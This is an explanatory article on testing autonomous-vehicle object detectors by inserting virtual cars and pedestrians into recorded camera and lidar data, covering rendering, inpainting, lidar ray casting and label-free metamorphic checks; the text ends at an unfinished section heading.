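# Testing object detectors for autonomous vehicles by inserting virtual objects into sensor data

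## What is tested when a virtual object is added to a real recording?

An autonomous vehicle depends on object detectors, programs that mark the cars, pedestrians and other objects in the data from its cameras and its lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). Engineers usually test a detector on recordings of real drives, but they can also add virtual objects to those recordings. For example, a program can insert a car into a photograph of an empty country road, near or far, on the left or on the right, scale it to suit the distance, and save a new image for each placement. The tester then runs the detector on all the images and notes the placements at which it fails to find the car. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) did this in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* with one road, one Honda Civic and 1,000 images, and found that the two detectors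 they tried did badly in different parts of the road.

In this field, "projecting" an object into a scene means adding it to the sensor data by computation, not shining its image onto the road. Everything else in the picture stays as the camera recorded it, so the test covers the detector and little else. It does not show whether the camera would have captured a real car well in the same place, or what the vehicle would have done next.

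### What a detector takes in and gives out

The detector receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, and a lidar scan as a list of points, each with three coordinates and a value for the strength of the reflection. The scanner used for KITTI, a widely used dataset of drives in and around Karlsruhe, records about 120,000 points per scan, according to *Vision meets Robotics* by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues. From either input, the detector computes a list of boxes, which are flat in an image and usually three-dimensional in a lidar scan. Each box has a class name, such as "car", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score ranks the boxes by confidence but may not be a true probability, so fewer than nine in ten of the boxes with a score of 0.9 may be right.

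Many detectors are convolutional networks, neural networks that apply the same small learned filters across the whole image. Filters in the early layers respond to simple things such as edges, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, up to whole cars. Although the filters are the same everywhere, such a detector may not find a car equally well at every position on a road. Moving the car also changes its size in the image and its background, and some of these combinations will have been common in the training images and others absent.

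*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main detector designs. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first generate candidate regions, then classify each region and refine its box. One-stage detectors, such as SSD, RetinaNet and the YOLO series, are faster because they skip the candidates and predict classes and boxes at all positions of the filtered image in a single pass. Several neighbouring positions tend to detect the same car, so most convolutional detectors finish with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it too much. YOLO26 omits this step, as do detectors built on transformers (a different type of network), which learn to output exactly one box per object.

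A detector can miss a car at any of these points, but the tester sees only that the box is missing, not which step failed. A two-stage detector may never propose the region containing the car, a one-stage detector may give the car too low a score, and the clean-up step may delete the box of a car that stands close behind another.

### How testers score the boxes

*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual scoring procedure. The tester keeps only the detector's boxes with confidence above a threshold and compares them with the true boxes, which come from the dataset's labels. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box is high enough, typically above 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

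The number of misses counted depends on the IoU limit. Suppose the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels and together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200 pixels. The IoU is 4,800 / 7,200, or about 0.67, so the detection is correct with a limit of 0.5. The KITTI benchmark's results page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012), requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. Under that rule, the same box is a false detection and the car is a miss, although the detector plainly responded to it.

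Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. If 20 cars are visible and the detector returns 16 boxes, 15 of them correct, its precision is 15/16 (94%) and its recall is 15/20 (75%). With a lower confidence threshold, it might return 25 boxes, 18 of them correct. Recall then rises to 90% and precision falls to 72%. Plotting precision against recall for all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision (AP). The mean AP over all classes is the mAP.

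AP scores mean little outside their own benchmark. The leading entry in KITTI's car ranking has an AP of 98.06% at the "moderate" level of difficulty. Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 mAP for their own YOLO26 models on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, where the score is an average over many classes and over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95. On either benchmark, AP depends on how many objects the detector misses and how confident it is in its boxes, but not on whether the missed objects have anything in common.

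### Isolated errors and blind spots

Two detectors with the same recall can differ greatly in how likely they are to miss the same object many times in a row. Detector A, for example, has a 5% chance of missing each object in each frame, regardless of earlier frames. The probability that it misses a given car in ten consecutive frames is 0.05^10, or about 10^-13. Detector B finds nineteen out of twenty objects in every frame but never finds the twentieth, such as a dark car at the far left of the road, so it is certain to miss that car ten times in a row. If all the objects stay in view equally long, both detectors have a recall of 95%.

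The difference is large on the road because a vehicle does not act on single frames. Another program, the tracker, links detections over time and remembers an object for a while after the detector misses it. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lets testers ignore a single missed frame in the middle of a track if they can show that it is irrelevant to the driving task. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives figures for the dangerous case, a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash. Detector A would produce a given run of fourteen misses with a probability of about 6 × 10^-19, while Detector B would produce it every time the stopped car was of a kind it cannot detect.

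Simulated drives behind another vehicle support the same conclusion. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions depended much more on how long the gaps between detections lasted than on the overall share of frames with a detection. Even with a low detection rate, the vehicle could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

Detector A is an idealisation. Standard tracking models assume that misses are independent from one moment to the next, but *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls this unrealistic for complex detectors with frequent updates, since detections at nearby moments are "highly correlated". Two frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture. *The missing link* (2021), on how to argue that a perception system is safe enough, does however accept independence for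 position errors caused by rain or snow in front of the sensor. For other causes, multiplying single-frame error rates together will make a run of errors seem far less likely than it is.

A blind spot is a describable set of conditions, such as a region of the road, in which the detector errs repeatedly. Unlike a driver's blind spot, which is a gap in the view, it is a fault in the network. A run of misses on one car is not enough to count as one, because the misses may be due to that particular car or the glare that afternoon. Blind spots are also called systematic errors. *ESCAPE* (2023) uses both terms for a model's failure over a group of instances with similar meaning, and *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) likewise looks for poor performance on "narrow but semantically coherent subgroups" of the data. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in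 *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, turn the idea into a procedure. They describe a scene by a list of attributes (the position, angle, type, colour and size of each car, the road, the background) and have an image generator produce nine versions that differ only in details the list doesn't specify. They then take the median of the detector's results, which hardly changes if the detector fails on one version but does change if it fails on most of them.

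Some blind spots are known to come from training. Jocher and colleagues describe one in earlier YOLO models. These models process a shrunken version of the image, and the smallest objects may fall between the points of its coarser grid. The training procedure then assigns no prediction to those objects, so the network learns nothing from them. Jocher and colleagues changed the assignment rule in YOLO26 to fix this.

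### Why recordings seldom show a blind spot

Recorded drives sometimes reveal conditions in which detectors tend to fail. *Failing to Learn* (2017) sorted detectors' suspected errors by the vehicle's location and found that they clustered at certain spots on the map. At one intersection, the missed cars were concentrated in a particular lane. This method works where many cars pass through the same conditions, but most conditions are rarer than that.

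Geiger and colleagues recorded six hours of traffic for KITTI on five days in September and October 2011, all in daytime. They left night, tunnels, fog and rain for later. The detection benchmark contains 80,256 labelled objects. Ten distances, five positions across the road, eight viewing angles, ten colours and five kinds of light already give 20,000 combinations, which leaves about four objects for each. Traffic does not cover these combinations evenly, because cars keep to their lanes and the camera mostly records them from behind. The recordings may contain no car standing crosswise in the oncoming lane. Foretellix's *The “Synthetic Sensor Input” problem in AV verification*, a post by a maker of testing software, adds that live drives contain few dangerous situations, that people have to label the recordings, and that a new arrangement of sensors may mean recording everything again.

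A miss in a recording is also hard to explain. Suppose the detector finds a white estate car in one image but misses a black sports car in another, where the car is further away, in shade and partly behind a van. Colour, shape, distance, light and occlusion all differ, and any of them could have caused the miss. A collection of street photographs is unlikely to contain two images that differ only in a car's colour, but Boreiko and colleagues could change these factors one at a time in their generated scenes. In one scene, a version of Faster R-CNN mistook a black sports car, partly hidden behind a green SUV, for a boat. When they changed only the car's colour, the detector identified it correctly and with high confidence.

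In the same study, a ranking by mAP, which is an average, was a poor guide to how detectors performed on the generated scenes. Of the five detectors in the main comparison, YOLOv5x6 had the best published mAP on COCO, at 54.1, against 52.4 for RT-DETR-l and 46.7 for the Faster R-CNN version. Across 1,200 generated scenes with two cars each, the order of these three was reversed. The study's error score, which is high where a detector has little confidence in a well-placed "car" box, was 31.5 for YOLOv5x6, 17.6 for RT-DETR-l and 11.2 for Faster R-CNN. Some of the reversal may be due to the set-up. YOLOv5x6 was trained on images of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels, while the generated examples in the paper measure 512 by 512 or less. An error score based on confidence also gives a worse result to any detector whose confidence scores are generally low.

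### The paired test and its neighbours

Inserting an object into a recording lets the tester try placements that are missing from the real recordings while holding the other conditions fixed. It also allows a paired test, in which the tester runs the detector on the original recording and on the edited copy and compares the outputs. The two versions differ only in the inserted object. In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), for example, they differ only in the pixels of the object and its shadow. The output for the edited copy should therefore contain one additional box, in a known place, and the other boxes should stay the same unless the new object covers something. If the new box is missing, or the detector no longer finds a car elsewhere in the image, the cause is either the object or some trace of the editing.

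Earlier tests of driving networks also compared pairs of images, but altered the whole picture. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, which applies nine changes to road images: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. The networks it tested returned a steering angle rather than bounding boxes. A driver would steer much the same way on the same road in slightly different light, so a large change in the angle counted as an error. DeepTest found thousands of these errors in three leading entries to a public competition run by Udacity, an online school. It chose images to increase neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of inputs activates, much as software testers try to run every line of a program.

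Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that DeepTest's images looked false. Its rain was lines drawn over a dry scene, and its fog looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed picture. They argued that with such images, nobody can tell whether an error comes from the driving network or from the test. They instead used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They trained it on frames from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to turn sunny highway scenes into snowy and rainy ones. As in DeepTest, they counted the cases in which the steering angle changed by more than a set amount, and found thousands.

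DeepTest and DeepRoad tested whether a model's output stays the same when it should. Inserting an object changes the correct output in a way the tester knows. The change is also local. If rain over the whole image shifts the steering angle, any pixel could be the cause, but if a detector misses an inserted car at one spot and finds it two metres further on, the tester can mark where on the road it failed.

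Full simulation offers even more freedom, since a game engine can draw any road, weather or traffic, but it is less realistic. When Foretellix published its post, game engines could not produce lidar or radar data. Foretellix also warned that a network trained on drawn scenes may pick up on their quirks, such as a sky that is too evenly blue. Another option is to skip the sensors and the detector and give the planning software a list of objects with some random error added. This helps test the planner but cannot reveal a detector's blind spots. When a virtual object is inserted into a recording, the rest of the scene is real, including the road surface, camera noise and roadside clutter, but the tester is limited to scenes that have been recorded.

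## How is a virtual object put into camera and lidar data?

The simplest way to add a car to a road image is to cut one out of another photograph and paste it in. This needs only the two pictures, and the pasted car has real paint, glass and reflections. But the car also keeps the viewing angle, lighting direction, sharpness and noise of its original photograph. If these do not match the new scene, the result contains artefacts, which are traces of the editing. More elaborate methods remove some of these artefacts, but they need more information about the scene, and some of the newest also alter parts of the picture that the tester may have wanted to keep.

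### Pasting and scaling a cut-out

Dreossi and colleagues describe an edited image by three numbers between 0 and 1: the car's position across the road, its position in depth, and the contrast of the picture. They call the set of possible combinations the modification space. Each combination corresponds to one image, so a tester can search three dimensions instead of the 1.4 million colour values in an image of 1,242 by 375 pixels. The car can move sideways only within the edges of the road. As it moves further away, it shrinks and approaches the vanishing point, where the edges of a straight road meet in the picture.

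The correct size follows from the pinhole model, which treats the camera as a box with a tiny hole through which light travels in straight lines:

image height = focal length × object height / distance

An object's height in the image, in pixels, is the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real height in metres, divided by its distance from the camera in metres. With a focal length of 721 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall has an image height of 721 × 1.5 / 20, or about 54 pixels, at 20 m and about 27 pixels at 40 m.

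The same formula gives where the wheels should touch the road. If the camera is 1.65 m above a flat road, the road surface 20 m ahead appears 721 × 1.65 / 20, or about 59 pixels, below the horizon. At 40 m it appears about 30 pixels below. The car's height in the picture and its wheels' distance below the horizon both halve, which is why sliding a cut-out along a straight line to the vanishing point gives the right size everywhere on a flat road. The same step in the picture covers more road when the car is further away. Moving the wheels from 59 to 30 pixels below the horizon takes the car 20 m further away, and the next 15 pixels take it another 40 m. A tester who spaces the placements evenly in the picture will therefore test many near positions and few distant ones.

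Scaling the cut-out corrects its size but not its viewpoint. A car straight ahead shows only its rear. If the car is 10 m ahead and 4 m to the left, the line of sight to it is about 22 degrees off straight ahead, so part of its side should be visible, but the cut-out still shows only the rear. A shrunken photograph of a near car also has the wrong proportions for a distant one. When a car 4.5 m long is 6 m away, its rear appears at 1.75 times the scale of its front, while at 40 m the ratio is only 1.11. The cut-out also has no shadow on the new road unless the tester draws one. If a detector misses such a car at the edge of the road, the cause may be the car's position or a view of the car that no real camera would record from there.

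### Rendering a 3D model with the camera's calibration

With a 3D model, the tester can turn the car to any angle and use a graphics program to render it as the recording camera would have captured it. The program needs the camera's focal length, image centre, lens distortion, and position and direction on the vehicle, which together make up the camera's calibration. *ReactBench-AD*, which inserts pedestrians and stationary cars into the path of a vehicle, describes this procedure in detail.

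The program first estimates where the ground is under the virtual car. It takes the lidar scan recorded with the image and fits a plane to the returns within 4 m of the chosen spot. It uses the lowest returns in each cell of a grid so that nearby objects do not tilt the plane. It accepts the fit only if at least 80 returns lie within 12 cm of the plane and several other conditions hold. These checks matter because a small height error can make the car seem to float or sink. For the camera in the example above, an error of 5 cm moves a car 10 m away up or down by nearly four pixels.

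Blender, a free 3D graphics program, then renders the object as if through an ideal pinhole camera, and a further step distorts the image to match the real lens. Because the direction and strength of the sun are unknown, the program lights the object from all around. It estimates the colour of the light from the sky in the images and its intensity from their median brightness. This lighting produces a contact shadow, the dark patch beneath a car where the body blocks the light, which keeps the wheels from appearing to hover.

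The method leaves out direct sunlight and the shadows it casts. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a car 1.5 m tall casts a shadow up to 2.6 m long. On a sunny day, the inserted car would lack this shadow, unlike the real cars next to it. Under an overcast sky, the omission would hardly matter.

Real objects closer to the camera must hide the inserted one, so the program needs the distance of the scene at every pixel. Lidar measures it only at scattered points. A neural network, Depth Anything V2, estimates it for the whole image but without a scale, which the program finds by comparing the estimate with the lidar points. The program then hides each pixel of the object where the scene is closer by more than 0.55 m or 4.5% of the object's distance, whichever is larger. This margin keeps errors in the estimate from putting the background in front of the car. But at 20 m the margin is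 0.9 m, so the program would draw the car over a real pedestrian standing half a metre in front of it. Such errors seem rare. The team checked 100 random views from one of its two datasets by hand and found no occlusion errors, which means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of the views contain one.

A rendered object is also cleaner than a photographed one, so the program blurs it slightly and adds noise at the level of the surrounding pixels. It shifts the object's white balance, highlights and saturation towards those of the surrounding pixels, and then a colour-matching network, PCT-Net, adjusts the object further. Colour matching can make an object harder to detect than the tester intended, for example when a dark car takes on the colour of the road. For one of the datasets, the program therefore averages the network's result with the earlier version, and discards the average if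 the object has lost more than half of its brightness contrast. The program then checks each edited image for changes outside the object and its shadow, because nothing else may change in a paired test.

The remaining issue is the quality of the object models. *ReactBench-AD* uses 42 human figures and seven cars, so it would not reveal that a detector has trouble with, say, an old delivery van.

### Letting a generative model paint the object

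A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from images and can then produce new images from noise alone. For inpainting, a program blanks out part of a photograph and the network fills the gap to match the surroundings. Nobody has to specify the sunlight, paint or reflections, because the network has learned from real photographs how these usually appear together.

If the network receives only the outline of the gap, its output is hard to control. It can fill the gap in many plausible ways and may paint a car facing the wrong direction. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the network two more inputs, a photograph of the object and a 3D box that fixes the object's position, size and heading. The network starts from noise and produces the edited image in 50 steps. A program then copies only the region inside the projected box back into the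 original photograph, with a soft transition at the edge. This leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, but any shadow the network added outside that region is lost.

The network has two further drawbacks for testing. It preserves the kind of car in the reference photograph but not its fine details, so two placements of the same car may differ in detail as well as position. It was also trained only on objects at least 100 pixels wide and high, at least 70% visible, and with at least 64 lidar points on them. Its training data therefore excluded distant and half-hidden cars, which testers have most reason to try.

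Another approach combines rendering with repainting. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) renders a 3D model of the object for each camera, using that camera's calibration. A video diffusion model then repaints all the camera views together, guided by the rendered object, its outline, and maps of the background's depth, surface directions and edges. This puts the object in the right place with lighting that fits, but the diffusion model regenerates the whole picture, so the result no longer forms an exact pair with the original. *ReactBench-AD* rejects such methods for this reason. The tester could also repaint the scene without the object for comparison, though the diffusion model may not paint the background the same way twice.

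Zeng and colleagues built their method to produce training data, which doesn't require exact pairs. Adding 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones raised a detector's mAP from 34.5 to 36.1. When they trained for twice as long, the gain shrank from 1.6 points to 0.3.

### Inserting objects into reconstructed scenes

A program can also reconstruct the recorded drive in three dimensions and render new photographs from the reconstruction, instead of editing the original ones. Neural radiance fields do this with a network that gives the colour and density at each point in space. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which a graphics card can draw in real time. The tester can then move the recorded cars or view the scene from a new position.

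Ljungbergh, Taveira and colleagues (2025) explain in *R3D2* that cars reconstructed from recorded drives are poorly suited to being inserted into new scenes. A car filmed only from behind has no front in the reconstruction, and any reconstructed car's colours include the light and shadow of the original recording. The team replaces such cars with complete 3D models and uses a diffusion model to add suitable light and shadow in a single step. To train the diffusion model, they reconstructed about 300 drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, removed the real cars and other road users, and put generated 3D copies in the same places. Rendering these scenes gives images with the right shapes but the wrong light, and the model learned to turn them into the original photographs, where the light is right.

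They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the features a neural network extracts from them (lower means more alike). For crops around the inserted objects, the distance fell from 30.0 without the diffusion model to 10.6 with it, close to the 9.0 of a reconstruction that kept the original road users. A pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original photographs improved much less, from 19.4 to 20.5 decibels, compared with 27.9 for that reconstruction. The diffusion model therefore makes the inserted cars look more like real cars in general, but they still don't closely match the particular cars they replace. Small misalignments between copy and original probably account for part of the difference.

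*DriveWeaver* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. Its diffusion model first paints the car into a masked area of the video, guided by a cloud of 3D points on the car's surface, and a reconstruction program then converts the painted car into Gaussian blobs for real-time use. *SCPainter* (2025) combines Gaussian models of the objects with depth points from the scene, and can show the inserted car from camera paths that the recording vehicle never took. Both are meant for simulations in which the vehicle may leave its recorded path. Tests on individual recorded frames do not need to change the camera path, and doing so would lose the original pixels.

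### Casting virtual laser beams

A lidar scan has no pixels to paint over. To add an object to its list of points, most testing tools imitate the scanner by ray casting. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, built their tool V2XGen on this method, which goes as follows:

1. The program puts a virtual lidar where the real one was, with the same number of beams, field of view and angular spacing, and computes the direction of every beam.
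2. It follows each beam to the first point where it meets the surface of the 3D model. This point becomes a new return. Beams that miss the model leave the scan unchanged.
3. It deletes the recorded points behind the object, since the object would have blocked those beams. Where a real object stands in front, it deletes the hidden part of the virtual one instead.
4. It removes a small random share of the new points and shifts the others slightly. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTest*, included this step because some pulses return too weak to register and every measurement has some error.

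Without the third step, the road and walls behind the car would show through it. But the step can also delete too many points. MultiTest draws a convex outline, one with no inward bends, around the object and removes every point behind that outline. A car's outline includes the gap between its wheels, so MultiTest also removes points on the road beyond that real beams would reach through the gap.

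The number of points on the car follows from the spacing of the beams. KITTI's scanner, a Velodyne HDL-64E, has 64 beams. If they are spread evenly over a vertical angle of 27 degrees, they are about 0.43 degrees apart. With 120,000 points per scan, each beam produces about 1,875 points per turn, one every 0.19 degrees. From 20 m, the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high covers about 5.2 by 4.3 degrees. That gives 27 columns and 10 rows, or about 270 points. At 40 m both angles halve, leaving about 13 columns and 5 rows, or 65 points. Doubling the distance therefore removes about three quarters of the points, not counting dropped returns.

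Scanners with fewer beams record fewer points per object. The scans used for *MObI* have 32 rows and 1,096 columns. If the columns cover a full turn and the rows are 1.3 degrees apart, the rear of the same car at 20 m receives about 50 points. Training objects needed at least 64, so the network can't have learned much about cars seen from behind at that distance or beyond.

Ray casting gets the shape and the spacing of the points right. The strength of each reflection is harder to simulate because it depends on the paint and glass as well as the angle of the surface. Removing returns at random is also a simplification, because the missing returns on a real car tend to cluster on windows and dark, shiny paint. A simulated scan can therefore have the right number of points but some in the wrong places.

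### Reusing scanned objects

Points from a real scan avoid these problems because they already include the strengths and gaps. An early method, GT-Aug, takes the points of a labelled object from one scan and adds them unchanged to another, without considering which objects would hide others. The points cannot simply be moved nearer or further away, because a car scanned at 20 m and moved to 40 m would still have about 270 points, while a real car at 40 m has 65.

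*Real3D-Aug* (Šebek, Pokorný et al., 2022) therefore keeps the object at its original distance and only rotates it around the scanner, which preserves the spacing of its points, the reflections and the gaps. A segmentation network first marks the road and pavement, so that the method can put vehicles and cyclists on the road and pedestrians along its edge. To handle occlusion, the method converts both the scene and the object into panoramic images in which each pixel holds a distance. In each pixel where the object is closer, it replaces the scene's points with the object's. If too few of the object's points remain visible, it abandons the placement.

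This method restricts where a car can be placed. The car can move only along a circle around the scanner, and it turns as it moves. For example, suppose a car was scanned 20 m straight ahead, parallel to the road. If the program rotates it 15 degrees to the left, it ends up about 5 m to the side and points 15 degrees away from the direction of the road. A tester who wants to measure how detection changes with distance needs many scanned cars, each with its own shape and colour, and so cannot change the distance alone.

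Šebek and colleagues developed the method to enlarge training sets, with mixed results. They trained the lidar detector PV-RCNN on KITTI scans with added pedestrians and cyclists. At the "moderate" difficulty level, AP for pedestrians was 66.6% with their method and 59.3% with GT-Aug, while AP for cyclists was 65.1% with their method and 72.6% with GT-Aug. More careful occlusion did not always make better training data, perhaps because the two methods also add different objects in different places. Testing has a different standard, because a see-through or half-buried object can cause an error that isn't evidence of how the detector handles real ones.

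### Keeping several sensors consistent

Many vehicles combine camera and lidar data in one detector. A tester who inserts a car into both must give it the same position, size and heading in each. Suppose the lidar points put the car at 20 m, but the image shows it 43 pixels high, as it would be at 25 m. No real car could produce this combination, so a miss may not indicate a fault in the detector.

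To make the camera and lidar data agree, one 3D model is placed in one coordinate system and both recordings are derived from it. The calibration includes a transformation from lidar to camera coordinates. Gao and colleagues measured the agreement as the IoU between the car's box in the image and the box of its lidar points projected into the image. It was 0.82 when they rendered both from one model, 0.30 when they copied a car from another frame, and 0.01 when a camera tool and a lidar tool worked separately. The vehicle carrying the sensors also moves during a scan. A lidar turning ten times a second takes a tenth of a second per scan, in which a vehicle at 36 km/h moves one metre. On one of its datasets, *ReactBench-AD* corrects each lidar return for this movement and allows for the camera reading its image line by line.

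With several cameras, the program renders the same model once for each view, using that camera's position and lens. It must not draw the object over the recording vehicle's bonnet. With several frames, the object has to stay still or move plausibly. *ReactBench-AD* covers four successive moments in up to four camera views. The program keeps a parked car's position fixed across frames, because fitting the ground separately for each frame would introduce small differences that make the car visibly jitter. Its crossing pedestrians walk at 1.4 m/s and are shown in successive phases of a stride, with some motion blur.

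The task is harder still in vehicle-to-everything (V2X) systems, because each lidar records the same object from a different side. In these systems, vehicles and roadside equipment share sensor data so that one vehicle can learn about a pedestrian whom only another has in view. Guo and colleagues define the inserted car's position in shared world coordinates and convert it into each vehicle's coordinates. The position must be on the road in every scan and free of other objects, and at least one helping vehicle must have more than a tenth of the car in view. V2XGen then gives each vehicle its own virtual lidar and calculates occlusion separately for each.

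V2XGen can also delete a real object, which is difficult because no scan shows what was behind it. The program removes the object's points, reconstructs the hidden road surface from the surrounding points, and casts beams to fill in the missing scan lines. If the object partly hid another car, the program puts a virtual car of the same size in that car's place. The tester can move, turn or resize an object by deleting it and inserting a new one, with turns limited to 30 degrees and size changes to 10%.

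Guo and colleagues tested V2XGen on V2V4Real, a dataset of real drives by cooperating vehicles, and compared it with single-vehicle editing methods applied to each scan. They measured realism with the Fréchet Range Distance, a lidar counterpart of the image measure described earlier. After one edit per scene, the average distance from real scans was 184 for V2XGen and 194 for the single-vehicle methods. After three edits, the averages were 218 and 249, respectively. V2XGen stayed closer to the real data, but its distance also grew with more edits.

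They then ran six cooperative detectors on edited scenes. A scene scored higher when a detector missed objects that were hidden from the main vehicle, or far from it, but in good view of a helper. A search kept the highest-scoring 15% of scenes. For one detector, V2X-ViT, this selection contained 1,891 errors on hidden objects, compared with 556 in a random selection. Because the score counts misses, this difference shows that the search works but doesn't measure how common such errors are.

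Retraining on the edited scenes raised the AP of all six detectors on the original scenes, by 2.2 to 3.8 points for five of them and by 8.8 points for the sixth. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, because the published comparison doesn't include a detector retrained for equally long on unedited scenes. Some may also come from training on the same roads, because the training and validation scenes came from random halves of the same test set.

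Guo and colleagues suspect that errors in the recorded vehicle positions made the retraining less effective. Such errors would also make the inserted cars easier to detect than real ones in one respect. When the detector combines scans from different vehicles, a real car appears in slightly different places because the conversion between the vehicles' coordinates is slightly wrong. V2XGen uses the same faulty conversion to place a virtual car in each scan, so the error should cancel out and the virtual car should line up exactly.

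## How does a test recognise an error without human labels?

An edited image is only useful as a test if the tester knows what the detector should find in it. For recorded drives, people usually draw the true boxes by hand, but an insertion program produces images much faster than people can label them. In 2019, Wang and Su tested eight detectors on 292,206 edited images with a tool called MetaOD. At one minute per image, labelling them would have taken about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. A search that chooses each placement based on the last result would also have to pause at every step while a person labelled the image. Software testers call it the oracle problem when they can run a program as often as they like but have no easy way to tell whether its output is right.

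In a paired test, the tester can check without human labels whether the detector finds the inserted object in its known place, and whether it still finds everything it found before the insertion.

### Checking the inserted object

A program that renders a 3D model can identify which pixels belong to the model. Gao and colleagues use the smallest rectangle around those pixels as the true bounding box, then score the detector as they would with human labels.

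In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used this check on detectors that find whatever a short text prompt describes. They started from 179 street images, each with one labelled obstacle on the road, and had a diffusion model paint invented objects over the obstacle, 20 times per image. An object counted as found if the detector produced a box with a score of at least 0.1 and an IoU above 0.5 with the object. With the prompt "object", the detector Grounding DINO missed 25 of the 179 real obstacles (14%) and 582 of the 3,539 painted objects (16%). With "something on the street", it missed 44% of the real obstacles and 54% of the painted objects. The check needed no new labelled boxes, but its result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

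It also needed some human work, because the diffusion model did not always paint an object. Sometimes it only altered the background slightly, or removed the obstacle without replacing it. The team looked through the images and discarded these cases. This check takes less time than drawing boxes, but someone has to do it for every image.

The true box is also less exact when a generative model paints the object. Grounding DINO's AP, averaged over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, fell from 55% on the real obstacles to 20% on the painted objects, but its AP at a limit of 0.5 stayed at about 65%. The detector found the painted objects about as often, but its boxes fitted the true ones less well. Mütze and colleagues suggest that the objects' lack of realism may be responsible. Another possible cause is that a painted object may not fill the region set aside for it, so a box drawn around that region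 would be too large.

The inserted object's known position reveals when a detector misses it, but does not reveal false detections. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) leaves false detections out of a similar check because a wrong box elsewhere in the image has no connection to the inserted object. Mütze and colleagues did count false detections, and found almost ten per image for Grounding DINO with the prompt "object". Many of these were probably correct boxes around parked cars and other things that the dataset does not label.

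### Comparing the boxes before and after

A test can use the objects already in the picture as a check, even if nobody has labelled them, by applying a metamorphic relation. This is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, explain the idea with a program that computes sines. Because sin(π + x) = −sin(x) for any x, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.4 can still check the program by running it on 0.4 and on π + 0.4. If the two results are not equal and opposite, at least one is wrong.

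In *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su apply this to inserted objects. Their relation can be written as

D(x) ≈ D(x + o) \ B(o)

Here x is the original image and x + o is the same image with object o inserted. D gives the detector's list of boxes, and B(o) stands for any boxes on the inserted object, which MetaOD removes before the comparison. The sign ≈ means equal within a stated tolerance. In words, the detector should find the same objects in both images, apart from the inserted one.

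The relation is easier to defend because it leaves out the new object. A detector that misses a pasted car may be reacting to an artefact, but the existing cars still have the pixels that the camera recorded. For the same reason, MetaOD does not let the new object overlap an existing one. If it covered half of a parked car, the detector could miss that car because it was partly hidden.

MetaOD uses mAP to allow for small changes in the detector's boxes. It treats the boxes on the original image as the correct ones and scores the boxes on the edited image against them. If nothing has changed, the mAP is 100%, and MetaOD reports an error for anything lower. A box can shift slightly without lowering the score, as long as its IoU with the old box stays above the limit. Boxes nearly always move slightly, so a test that required identical boxes would produce many false alarms, as Gao and colleagues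 note. *TigAug* (2025), which tests detectors of traffic lights, still uses mAP for this purpose. The detections should stay the same when it adds rain or camera blur, and change to match when it edits the traffic light itself.

MetaOD cuts objects out of other pictures, selects one for each scene and pastes it near existing objects, then moves it step by step. In a pilot study, this guided placement produced 2,529 errors, 74% more than the 1,454 from random placement. In the full test, the eight detectors, four of which were commercial services, failed on 38,345 of the 292,206 images (13%), with individual failure rates between 10.5% and 15.6%. Wang and Su also used failing images to retrain a detector.

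These percentages come from 2019 detectors and images chosen to cause errors, so they do not give the error rate of a current detector on ordinary roads. They do show that adding an object often changed what the detectors reported about the rest of the image, although the new object hid none of the existing ones.

MetaOD's relation does not cover the new object, so missing every inserted car would not count as an error. Later tools such as MultiTest also require the detector to find the new object. Guo and colleagues add a rule for deletion, under which the detector should no longer report the deleted car but should report everything else as before.

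### An example with three cars

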